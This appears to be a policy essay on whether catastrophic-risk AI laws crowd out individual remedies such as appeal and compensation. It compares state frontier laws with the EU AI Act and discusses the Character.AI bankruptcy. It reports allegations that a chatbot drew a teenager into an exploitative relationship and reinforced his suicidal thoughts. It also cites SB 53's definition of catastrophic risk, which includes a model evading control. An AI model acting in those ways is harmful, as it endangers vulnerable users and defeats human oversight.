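# Does a Catastrophic-Risk Framing Crowd Out Individual Redress in AI Law?

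## Limiting risk to the public and repairing harm to a person

Governments write laws about artificial intelligence for two purposes. One is to limit harm across a population, usually by putting duties on the companies that build or use the software and having a public authority supervise them. The other is to help someone who has been harmed find out what happened, get the decision changed, or receive money for the loss. Both purposes apply when a bank's scoring program turns down creditworthy applicants, because the regulator wants to know how often the program errs and the applicants want their loans.

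California, New York and Illinois have recently adopted statutes on the risk that the most powerful AI models could contribute to mass deaths or enormous damage, and the European Union also has rules on large-scale risks from such models. Critics suspect that this focus on catastrophe displaces help for individuals, such as a rejected loan applicant. Others reply that the law can pursue both aims, or that prevention should come first. These positions are hard to judge without clear definitions of "regulation", "remedy" and "displace".

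### Reducing expected harm

Lawyers call the population-wide approach risk regulation. It is much older than AI, and governments use it for food, medicines, pollution and banks. Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, identifies its typical features. The rules address future harm, and an expert agency usually enforces them, whereas a court would enforce a claim for damages. The goal is to reduce total harm, without guaranteeing restitution to any individual victim. Risk regulation also starts from a decision to allow the technology. A ban aims to prevent the harm altogether, whereas a risk regulator accepts the danger that remains after reasonable precautions in return for the benefits.

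The main instrument in AI law is the impact assessment. Before releasing a system, a company identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad it would be, takes measures against it and records all of this. Some laws also require the company to monitor the system after release, and let a regulator inspect the records or impose fines. Singapore's voluntary framework, one of Kaminski's examples, defines risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its probability. Multiplying that by the number of people exposed gives the expected harm, which is roughly what a risk regulator tries to reduce.

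Suppose hiring software screens a million applicants a year and wrongly rejects 2 percent of them, or 20,000 people. A new rule makes the developer clean up its training data, and the error rate falls to 1 percent. The regulator would consider this an excellent result, since 10,000 fewer people are wrongly rejected each year. But the rule doesn't require anyone to tell the 10,000 people who are still wrongly rejected that software rejected them, or to look at their applications again.

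There are still good reasons to limit risk to the public as a whole. Kaminski notes that AI harms tend to occur at scale, that claimants struggle to prove what caused them, and that some are still only possibilities when the rule has to apply. Victims may also not recognise that they have been wronged. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) discusses the tutoring company iTutorGroup, whose hiring software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. Each applicant saw only their own rejection, which was little evidence of discrimination. Only the pattern across applicants revealed it, and a federal agency brought the case.

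### Putting one decision right

A remedy starts with an identified person, a decision already made about that person, and a body that can change the decision or order payment. The body might be a company's complaints department, a regulator, a court, or an ombudsman (an independent official who settles disputes without a trial). Some laws also contain a private right of action, which lets a person sue over a breach without waiting for a public authority to enforce the law.

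Due process means a fair procedure, with notice of the decision, the reasons for it, and a chance to answer before someone impartial. In American constitutional law it binds the government, though people who write about AI often want something like it from private lenders and employers. Contestation is narrower and means challenging a particular decision before someone with the power to change it. Compensation is payment for a loss, and it may arrive long after changing the decision would help. The Dutch government paid €30,000 each to families whom officials, with the help of an algorithm, had wrongly accused of benefits fraud. The money provides some relief, but a family might reasonably have preferred a proper hearing before the accusation harmed them.

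Individual redress includes explanation, review, correction and compensation. Pi and Proctor also include apologies, support for a victim's recovery, and commitments to stop using the AI system.

Legal writers often divide the field into "ex ante" measures, which come before harm, and "ex post" measures, which come after it. The distinction is useful up to a point, but an ex post measure is not necessarily a remedy. If a developer reports a serious incident to a state emergency office after the harm, the injured person gets nothing from the report unless a further procedure uses it to provide a correction or a payment.

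Rights to redress can also be much weaker in practice than they appear in writing. Pi and Proctor offer a way to check this by dividing the process into four steps, any of which can fail.

Redress depends on someone bringing a claim, and that person must know that software played a part. Pittsburgh began using a predictive policing algorithm in February 2017, but the public learned of it only in October 2018, from a paper by university researchers. For those twenty months, residents with good grounds to object did not know about the algorithm.

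The claimant then has to find the right body. Customers alleged that the Apple Card, a credit card, treated men and women with near-identical finances differently, and according to reports at the time, "no appeal worked". Whether or not the allegation was correct, a customer in that position needs to know who outside the company can take the complaint. It could plausibly be a financial regulator, an anti-discrimination agency or a court, and choosing the wrong one causes delay.

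Obtaining evidence is often even harder. Schools in Houston rated teachers with a program from the software company SAS Institute, and teachers could lose their jobs over a poor rating. SAS treated the algorithm as a trade secret, so teachers who suspected an error could not check their ratings and had to go to federal court.

Last, the person must receive a decision that helps them. British exam boards withdrew grades that an algorithm had assigned and went back to teachers' assessments. That corrected the grades but could not restore the opportunities students had lost during the delay. Someone who receives an inadequate decision also needs somewhere to appeal.

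Real cases do not follow this order. For example, a document that turns up late may show that the complaint belongs before a different body. The steps are still a good test of a law, because a law can satisfy three of them and fail people at the fourth. A right to an explanation helps with evidence, but it does not help a person who never learns that software was involved, or who gets an explanation but has nobody to turn to with the power to reverse the decision.

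### What the thresholds count

Statutes about the most powerful models, often called frontier safety laws, mostly use aggregate thresholds, or triggers set by a total, to define which companies and dangers they cover.

| Quantity | Trigger | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations in California, New York and Illinois; more than 10^25 in the EU | Which models the law covers |
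| Developer revenue | More than $500 million in the previous year, in the three states | Which developers carry the heaviest duties |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 people, from a single incident | Which dangers count as catastrophic in the state laws |
| Damage to property | More than $1 billion, from a single incident | The same |

The law firm Skadden, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), finds that the three states' laws use the same figures for revenue and training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while building a model. It notes that New York adds a condition that the compute cost more than $100 million. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the three laws' definitions of catastrophic risk virtually identical.

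By contrast, under the current text of the EU AI Act in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to belong in the class with systemic risk. The Commission can also decide to place a model in that class. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable general-purpose models. Examples in the recital that Hannes Snellman reproduces in *CHAPTER V* include major accidents and disruption of critical sectors.

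Training compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it as a first filter to identify models for closer scrutiny, alongside other measures and with regular updates. A fixed threshold becomes outdated as training runs grow and algorithms improve. The research group Epoch AI projects that more and more models will cross it as training runs grow. Better algorithms also let developers build very capable models below it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, as the Chinese outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish added that a 10^26 trigger alone can miss capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10^25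 since June. The state trigger therefore already misses some of the models its drafters presumably had in mind.

The position of the compute threshold makes almost no difference to the rejected loan applicant, though, because a bank's scoring program may need only a minute fraction of that compute, and the bank is probably not a model developer. Adding up small losses doesn't help much either. At €30,000 each, and treating a euro as a dollar, it would take more than 33,000 Dutch families to pass $1 billion. Even then, their losses would fall outside the definition in California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.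 Such a law can therefore exclude a plainly wrong decision about one person. That is not obviously a fault, since other safety laws, such as fire codes, don't cover loan refusals either.

### Catastrophe is one kind of risk

The complaint that risk regulation neglects individual victims is different from the complaint that worry about catastrophe neglects them. Kaminski was writing in April 2023, before any of the three state frontier laws, and her examples included hiring tools, facial recognition and biased data. Her objection that risk regulation typically offers neither compensation nor individual process is mostly about rules for ordinary present-day harms.

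The catastrophic-risk framing is the narrower idea that rare, very large-scale harms are the main reason to regulate AI. SB 53 fits this framing well. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), contrasts the statute's concern with more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and privacy. The EU AI Act has rules aimed at catastrophic risk, but it also regulates other risks through its duties on high-risk systems, such as software for hiring and credit.

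If statutes on hiring bias leave out individual remedies about as often as frontier safety laws do, the omission probably comes from risk regulation in general or from legislators' dislike of lawsuits. The catastrophic framing would then explain very little of it. To show that the framing crowds out individual remedies, a critic needs evidence that it has an effect beyond those other causes.

### Three claims inside "crowding out"

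Economists say that government borrowing crowds out private investment when investment falls because borrowing rose. Crowding out in AI law requires the same causal link. If a legislature has done a lot about catastrophe and little about loan refusals, that does not show crowding out, since it might have done just as little about loan refusals anyway. The charge that a catastrophic-risk framing crowds out individual redress covers at least three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

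The psychological version of the claim is that hearing about catastrophe lowers people's concern about present harms. Researchers can test this fairly directly by randomly assigning people to read about catastrophic AI risk or something else, then asking everyone how much they worry about biased hiring or wrongful refusals. Lower concern among those who read about catastrophe would support the claim. No difference in a large sample would count against it, and higher concern would count against it more strongly. The wording of the question matters a lot. If researchers ask people to rank dangers, moving catastrophe up the list pushes another danger down, even if nobody has become less concerned about it. A result about the public is also only indirect evidence about legislators.

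Another claim is that laws written with catastrophe in mind omit remedies or weaken the ones people already have. Omission is the weaker evidence, for the reason given in the fire-code example. Much stronger evidence would be a legislature striking a right of appeal from a bill while adding duties about catastrophe, or a frontier safety law narrowing an existing legal claim. It would count against the claim if the same legislature passed both frontier safety laws and automated-decision laws (laws on the use of software to make or shape decisions about particular people) in the same few years. So would a clause like the one in SB 53 under which its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", although such a clause protects only people who already have a legal claim.

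The remaining claim is that lawmakers give up remedies in exchange for safety rules. A developer might accept safety duties in return for a safe harbor, which protects those who meet stated conditions from liability. Or Congress might adopt national safety standards and, in the same bill, preempt (displace) the state laws under which people could have sued. Evidence of such a trade would be a bill's text or negotiating record that ties the safety rules to the loss of remedies, together with immunity or preemption broad enough to cover ordinary claims about loans and jobs. Narrow preemption would count against the claim. SB 53 overrides local rules only if they were adopted since the start of 2025 and specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a city's ordinance on hiring software survives.

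Even a clear tie between safety rules and preemption doesn't prove that one led to the other. If companies would have sought and won the same preemption with no safety rules on offer, then people's remedies were not given up in exchange for those rules. The size of the loss also depends on the four steps, because losing a right to sue that claimants regularly use is worse than losing one for which nobody can ever obtain the evidence.

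## The argument that catastrophic-risk law displaces individual remedies

The legal argument for displacement is older than the frontier safety laws. Its premise is that a legislature that treats AI's harms as risks has already decided, perhaps without noticing, whose losses will count in law and who may complain about them. Journalists and activists have since accused AI companies of talking about the end of humanity to distract legislators from wrongful refusals and biased software.

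### From an injury to an error rate

Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) gives the fullest version of the legal argument. She compares five instruments: the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR); the draft EU AI Act; the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress; a Washington State bill on government software; and voluntary guidance from the American standards agency NIST. All five rely on some form of risk assessment, usually by the organisation that builds or uses the software. Kaminski argues that risk assessment carries "policy baggage", meaning habits and weaknesses that regulators know from its earlier use on chemicals, food additives and nuclear reactors.

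One problem with a risk framing is that risk analysts study populations, and averages tend to hide the differences between their members. "Even immense individual harms may get dismissed", Kaminski writes, if the benefit to everyone else is large enough. Kaminski also borrows the term "techno-correctionist" from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin to describe the readiness to allow a technology despite its dangers. Regulators try to repair the software and seldom ask whether anyone should be using it.

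One of her cases is an algorithm that American health systems and insurers used to pick patients for extra care. It used patients' past medical costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients had generated lower costs than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the algorithm cut the number of Black patients it picked by more than half. The researchers who found this in 2019 recommended choosing a better outcome for the algorithm to predict. That is a sensible fix for later patients, but those it had already passed over would still be counted only in an error rate, as with the hiring software whose developer cleaned up its data.

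This is how laws come to omit individual recourse even when no one opposes it. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have required companies to record whether people could contest or appeal a decision, but not to let them do so. Kaminski finds a right to contest in only two of the five instruments, the GDPR and the Washington bill. She complains in her shorter paper of the same year that "the individual gets lost."

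### The case for a hearing

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, had already noticed that most American proposals would regulate whole systems before any harm occurred. They argued "instead—or really, in addition" for an individual right to contest AI decisions. The words "in addition" mean they were not asking legislators to give up risk regulation.

Kaminski and Urban sort contestation procedures along two lines. The first is whether the law sets detailed rules for the procedure or only a broad standard. The second is whether it guarantees only a procedure or also gives the person grounds on which to win. The second matters a great deal to a rejected loan applicant, because if she has only a procedural right, the bank must reconsider but may refuse her again for the same bad reason. Kaminski and Urban also study procedures that private companies already run, including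 the one for disputed credit card charges under the Fair Credit Billing Act. Such procedures are a partial answer to the worry that hearings can't keep up with software.

A hearing might correct the decision, and it treats the applicant as someone the bank owes an answer. Other people can benefit too. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that a challenge to one decision can uncover an error throughout the system.

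A right to a hearing can exist in law and be nearly worthless. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes this happening in American government agencies, whose software ended people's Medicaid and food stamps and identified parents who supposedly owed child support. Some wrongly identified parents never received notice, and courts entered default judgments against them. The benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so hearing officers had very little to review. Officers also tended to assume that the computer was right.

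An expert witness could weaken that assumption, but Citron doubts that courts would require the government to provide one. Under the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, courts weigh what the person stands to lose, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce mistakes, against the safeguard's cost to the government. Suppose it costs $300,000 to work out why a program made its decision, and the claimant has $2,000 at stake. The examination looks far too expensive, even if the same fault has cost thousands of other people just as much. The government would pay the full cost in the first case, while the benefit would be spread over every later case that the program would have got wrong.

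Her proposed solution is partly to regulate systems. She wants officials to check the quality of the software by investigating it themselves, which would replace some of what hearings can no longer do. So even the writer who did most to describe the collapse of individual process does not think that process can recover by itself.

### How a frontier safety law passes a loan applicant by

Critics of frontier safety laws can illustrate these arguments with a hypothetical case in which a lender uses a scoring tool to decide a million loan applications and wrongly refuses 1 percent of them. If each of those 10,000 applicants loses $2,000, perhaps by taking a more expensive loan elsewhere, they lose $20 million in total.

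Under a frontier safety law, the developer owes its duties to the state. If the developer breaks them, public officials decide whether to act, and a fine does not compensate anyone. *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, a forum post that compares the EU, California and New York rules, concludes that they create no new private recourse and leave liability mostly unchanged. An applicant therefore cannot invoke the law if officials are busy or reasonably think other cases matter more.

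The lender would probably never come under the law. The losses from its tool amount to 2 percent of the $1 billion trigger, and nobody has died. At $2,000 per person, losses would reach $1 billion only if the tool wrongly refused 500,000 people, half of everyone who applied, and even then they would not come from a single incident. Ordinary software can cause this kind of harm. *The Automated Administrative State* describes how programmers entered wrong rules into public benefits systems, more often by mistake than by malice, and how the systems then cut people off without explanation. A California State Assembly committee treats decision systems and frontier models separately in its analysis, associating the first with "erroneous denials of opportunities and rights" and the second with rapidly advancing general abilities. A threshold designed to identify frontier models will miss most harmful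 decision systems.

Safety disclosures don't help the applicant much either. She needs to know what data the lender held about her, how the tool weighed it, and how it treated people with similar finances. A frontier developer's plan for preventing cyberattacks and biological weapons contains none of this information. *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* rightly notes that risk assessments and incident reports could help someone who has to prove negligence. They might be very valuable to the victim of an attack that the developer had predicted in writing, but they don't cover the model or the kind of harm in the loan applicant's case.

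Kaminski adds that lawsuits produce information as well as use it. She cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who found that class-action lawyers with money at stake uncovered facts that regulators had missed, and that the resulting public outrage pushed regulators to respond. If nobody can sue over the scoring tool, the regulator may also learn less about it.

### The charge of distraction

The remaining mechanism is political. A bill on catastrophic risk takes up drafting time, committee hearings and favours that a legislature could have used for a bill on loan refusals. Several critics think AI companies are well aware of this.

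Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI executives with tobacco executives in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that monitors automated decisions. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to respond to evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives use a new strategy of drawing attention to enormous harms that have not happened, which makes documented harms seem small and makes the companies seem like the only people able to control their creations.

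The evidence is mainly a sequence of events. American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause on new language models, but none of them paused. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the language of an open letter on extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril writes that within months she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act.

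Other critics focus less on motive than on which harms should count as risks. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests, surveillance and routine discrimination in housing as dangers regulators should investigate. Asked about existential risk in Strickland's *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini replied that the "x-risk" that concerned her was being "excoded", or harmed by AI systems. She included systems that "kill people slowly" by keeping them from health care, housing and work.

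Kayser-Bril's sequence of events fits the theory of distraction, but it also fits other explanations. Companies that disliked the cost of the AI Act would have lobbied against it even if no one had mentioned extinction. Their failure to pause might show that they never meant their warnings, or that each was afraid to stop while its rivals carried on. Kayser-Bril thinks a secret agreement unlikely and suggests that the executives saw that the story worked. Distraction would also be a strange strategy in one respect, because a company that advertises a danger invites laws against it, and three American states have now passed such laws. A critic could reply that these laws impose only light duties and that the companies avoided stricter ones. That may be right, but showing it would require knowing what stronger laws the legislatures would otherwise have passed.

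The claim that attention is in fixed supply also needs evidence, and survey experiments can test it at least for the public. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) cites climate research for the view that policy debates have "limited attention bandwidth". But the paper is about the habit of blaming individual users, so it only indirectly supports the claim that a catastrophic-risk framing crowds out individual redress.

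Kolt (2024) saw the opposite imbalance in the same debate, arguing that proposals such as the EU AI Act mainly addressed immediate risks and left a gap in the rules on larger and longer-term dangers. The two concerns can't each have drawn attention away from the other at the same time, although both may well have received less than they deserved.

### Who or what caused the gap?

If California repealed its frontier safety law, the 10,000 applicants would be no better off, because the law left their existing rights alone and repealing it would not give them new ones. The arithmetic of the scoring tool shows that a frontier law leaves a gap, but not that the law caused it. In most of the examples above, the gap existed before the law.

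Citron described worthless hearings in 2008, and Kaminski and Urban found in 2021 that American proposals neglected individual rights. Both findings predate the turn to existential risk, which Kayser-Bril dates to 2023. Unless an earlier, less prominent version of the catastrophic framing existed, something else must explain the neglect before then.

Several obstacles in American law could explain why individuals struggle to get redress, and they would exist even if nobody had ever worried about AI catastrophe. Kaminski mentions the lack of a comprehensive federal privacy law, the difficulty of proving causation, and individually small losses that involve no physical injury. The Supreme Court has also made it harder to sue in federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), it held that people lacked standing to seek damages over errors in credit files that the agency had not shared with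 anyone else.

Kaminski, too, was writing mainly about ordinary harms. The five laws and proposals she examines all address inaccuracy and bias. Her critique arguably applies most strongly to a bias audit, which deals with the applicant's exact problem but gives the applicant nothing. She calls risk regulation "arguably well suited" to precautions against catastrophe, and states that none of the five gives companies immunity. People who quote her against frontier safety laws are treating her argument about a legal tool, risk regulation, as an argument about catastrophic risk.

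Concern about catastrophe can also lead to support for lawsuits. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. The institute also published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it is hard to treat that letter purely as a device for protecting companies. But because the bill covers only catastrophic harm, it would give some victims a strong remedy without giving the loan applicants a new one.

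Two parts of the displacement argument still hold. First, risk regulation has taken away remedies in at least one other field. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal regulation of medical devices preempted patients' claims under state law. An AI statute with a liability shield could do the same openly. Second, Kaminski warns of path dependency. Legislators may think of an impact assessment as a first step, then find that companies, officials and campaigners have organised around it and nobody has the energy for a second. If this happens, bills on automated decisions should stall more often in places that have recently passed a safety law than in similar places that haven't.

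### What Kaminski would add

Kaminski had argued for risk regulation herself, and she includes her earlier work among the writing that paid too little attention to the consequences of such regulation. She wants to keep it, and her first proposals would make it stronger. They include bans on software that has no scientific basis, such as hiring tools that claim to read an applicant's personality, and licences that a regulator can withdraw when harm appears. She also wants companies to plan for worst cases, and public bodies rather than companies to define terms like "discrimination".

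Kaminski would add individual rights and liability to this. People would get notice, an explanation and a way to contest the decision. Lawsuits could compensate people and alert regulators to what they had missed. Where lawsuits don't work well, she suggests that a law could include a compensation scheme instead.

The scoring tool example shows why a right to contest might attract even a regulator who cares only about total costs and benefits. Suppose the tool refuses 200,000 people, 10,000 of them wrongly, and human review costs $150 per refusal. Reviewing every refusal would cost $30 million to undo $20 million of harm, so it would fail a strict cost-benefit test. If people can appeal instead, and 30,000 do, including 6,000 who were wrongly refused, the reviews cost $4.5 million and can undo $12 million of harm.

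This works only because 60 percent of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, against about 13 percent of the rest. That gap is possible, since people often know things about their finances that are missing from the tool's data. But if both groups appealed at the same rate of 15 percent, the reviews would reach only 1,500 of the wrongly refused and save $3 million, less than they cost. A lender that hides its use of software or gives no reasons pushes the result toward that loss. Kaminski's other argument, that a hearing respects the dignity of the person affected, does not depend on these numbers.

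Many people will never appeal alone, even when the law allows it. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, by Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri, therefore proposes giving groups affected by an AI system their own rights, including several forms of a group right to contest it. The 10,000 applicants could then challenge the scoring tool together, with $20 million at stake instead of $2,000 each.

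## The arguments that the two do not compete and that prevention should come first

A legislature could give groups a right to contest a scoring tool and also require frontier developers to guard against biological weapons. Defenders of catastrophic-risk laws can therefore say that the 10,000 loan applicants should get their remedy as well. A stronger position is that prevention should come first, because nobody can repair a catastrophe afterwards. People can hold both views, but if a government offers safety duties in return for fewer lawsuits, only the second view could justify accepting.

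### Separate duties on separate companies

SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on a few very large developers. An automated-decision law mostly puts duties on banks, employers and landlords, who may have to tell people about the software and consider their objections. A bank's appeals office costs the same whether or not a frontier developer has tested if its model can help someone make nerve agents. So for most companies, complying with one law doesn't use up money or staff needed to comply with the other.

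The two laws are harder to separate when an employer screens applicants with a frontier model. The developer may then have duties under both, and it could ask for relief from one in exchange for accepting the other. That is a reason to watch the bargaining, but the duties still don't conflict.

Safety duties can even help victims prove their claims. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to accompany the AI Act. Kolt calls them "two sides of the same coin", since the Act would prevent harm and the directive would help victims obtain compensation. Under the directive, if a claimant showed that a company had broken certain duties in the Act, the court would presume that the breach caused the harm. Courts could also order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. But the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal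 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### Complements and substitutes

There is reason to expect that concern about catastrophic risks from AI increases concern about its immediate harms. Someone who learns that a developer can't reliably control its most powerful model has reason to trust companies' assurances about software less, and may become more suspicious of the program that refused their loan. Economists would call the two concerns complements, like printers and ink, because more of one leads to more of the other. The charge of distraction treats them as substitutes, where more of one leads to less of the other. Survey experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found at least that headlines about catastrophe did not reduce concern about immediate harms.

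Concerns compete when their supporters need the same fixed resource, such as a committee's time or a foundation's budget. Opponents can also exploit a long list of worries by answering only the weakest one. But a bill about phones in schools would also use the committee's time, so a critic would still have to show that catastrophic risk takes more than its share.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who used to make the distraction argument, has publicly said he was wrong. He had worried that the distraction would affect both individual opinion and the coalitions that influence policy, and he now thinks neither worry has come true. He thinks AI safety and AI ethics campaigners have benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, although they have generally been unwilling to work together.

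In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggest how the two camps might cooperate. They borrow the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons without resolving their deeper disagreement. For example, one campaigner might support independent audits because of discrimination and another because of loss of control. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, ask both camps to separate the assessment of a particular risk from the politics of risk. They fear that if the quarrel continues, neither kind of risk will be managed properly.

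This sort of agreement is useful, but it probably lasts only until the allies have to choose between priorities. Auditors use different tests to look for knowledge of weapons than to look for bias in loan decisions, and if there is money for only one set of tests, the allies will resume the argument they had put aside. An audit also does nothing for the loan applicant unless someone in the alliance insists that affected people be able to see and use the results.

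### Deregulation as a rival explanation

If the two kinds of law are compatible, something else must explain why remedies are so often missing. The most obvious explanation is general opposition to regulation, from companies that would have to pay claims and from politicians who think rules hold back growth. If so, safety duties and remedies should tend to decline together, whereas remedies should shrink where safety duties grow if crowding out is the main cause.

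Some events fit the deregulation account well. Biden's order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and told agencies to address algorithmic discrimination in areas such as housing and public benefits. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, after much of the industry had opposed it, even though it focused on catastrophic risk. Colorado's repeal of its 2024 law on high-risk AI may be another example.

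The EU's liability directive is harder to classify. The Commission dropped it while the AI Act's duties on the most capable models stayed in place, which is the pattern crowding out would produce. However, the directive was only a proposal, and dropping a proposal is much easier than repealing a law such as the AI Act.

Industry pressure alone does not easily explain why some AI laws are weak, since three states still passed frontier safety laws. Those laws may have passed because they cost a few rich developers a modest amount, while a right to sue over automated decisions would expose thousands of businesses to claims and lead more of them to lobby against it. If so, remedies would be harder to pass than safety duties even if legislators had never considered catastrophic AI risk.

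### Losses that nobody can repair

Even if prevention and redress are compatible, a government that can't do everything has to choose which to do first. The argument for putting prevention first starts from the limits of remedies, which generally restore less the larger the harm. A bank that wrongly refused a loan can grant it a month late. After a death, a court can only order a payment to the family. After an engineered pandemic that killed a large part of the population, there might be no solvent defendant to sue and perhaps no working court.

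Redress also works best when mistakes repeat, because one successful appeal can expose a fault that a lender then fixes for later applicants. A sufficiently bad catastrophe happens once, so legislators can't learn from early cases which precautions to require.

Kolt's *Algorithmic Black Swans* is the fullest legal version of this concern. Kolt takes "black swan" from the writer Nassim Taleb, who used it for extreme events that are hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards. Kolt argues that people, including lawmakers, routinely overlook such events, and that conventional risk analysis encourages them to dismiss anything improbable or hard to quantify. The paper's proposals include giving worst-case outcomes more weight in cost-benefit analysis and using several regulatory strategies that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, much as an investor spreads money across assets.

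Kolt does not put the loan applicants second, though. Kolt begins by holding policymakers responsible for fairness, privacy and accountability as well as for longer-term risks, and complains that the longer-term risks have received far fewer resources. The article also describes the law before California, New York and Illinois adopted their frontier statutes, so the gap it identified is narrower now. Kolt gives reasons to take catastrophe seriously, but ranking prevention above redress requires a further argument.

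### The judgment-proof problem

One argument for putting prevention first is that lawsuits are a weaker deterrent when the possible harm exceeds what the defendant owns. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay what a court orders. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 how being judgment-proof weakens the incentive to be careful.

A developer worth $50 billion might release a new model that has a 2 percent chance of causing $500 billion of harm. If the harm occurs and every victim wins in court, the company can pay only $50 billion, a tenth of the loss, and the victims bear the other $450 billion.

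Now suppose the company can buy a safety measure that costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of disaster to 1 percent. The measure prevents an expected $5 billion of harm (1 percent of $500 billion), so it is worth buying. But it saves the company's owners only an expected $500 million (1 percent of $50 billion), so if they care only about money, they will refuse to buy it. Larger awards don't change the calculation, because even if a court orders $5 trillion in damages, the company can pay only $50 billion. A regulator can require the measure before release.

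Real developers have other reasons to be careful, including their reputations and their employees' consciences. The problem also varies greatly between companies, since Alphabet could pay for a disaster that would bankrupt a start-up many times over. Compulsory insurance would help if the insurer inspected the model and charged more for a dangerous one, but Kolt warns that some losses may be too large for any single insurer to cover. Law professor Gabriel Weil would instead let courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to disaster, while the company can still pay.

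Lawsuits may also deter too little even when the company has plenty of money. Kolt's example is a tool that writes computer code. A security flaw in the code would most hurt users of the finished software, who may never have heard of the tool. If 10 million of them lost $50 each, the toolmaker could afford the $500 million, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $50. Those who did might find it difficult to blame the toolmaker, because the engineers who failed to check the code could be liable instead.

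### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, whose users chat with fictional AI characters, is a recent example of a defendant running out of money. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that its chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Other families brought similar claims.

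Some of those claims were settled, at least in outline, before the bankruptcy filing. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that Garcia and the plaintiffs in four other cases reached settlements in January 2026 with the company, its two founders and Google. The terms were not available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case that month but allowed 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit. Jones's *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026) places the settlement and dismissal in October. The two dates may refer to different stages of the same process.

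Suing a defendant with money helped these families. Character.AI's founders had returned to Google in 2024 in a deal worth about $2.7 billion, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits* gives that deal as the reason plaintiffs also named Google as a defendant. Without the settlement terms, nobody outside the cases can tell how much Google paid, if anything.

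Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The costs alone were probably enough. Total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to figures from the chief executive's declaration that 404 Media first reported and Bot Mutiny relays. In the first eight months of 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, not including staff or legal costs.

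People with unresolved claims against Character.ai now have to compete with its other creditors. In early December the company chose a buyer that bid more than $32 million for its platform, and accepted $20 million from Disney for a licence to some of its technology. Only $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two bids bring in $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the company owes. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August, and at that rate it would lose over $20 million more between the filing and the planned closing date of 31 December.

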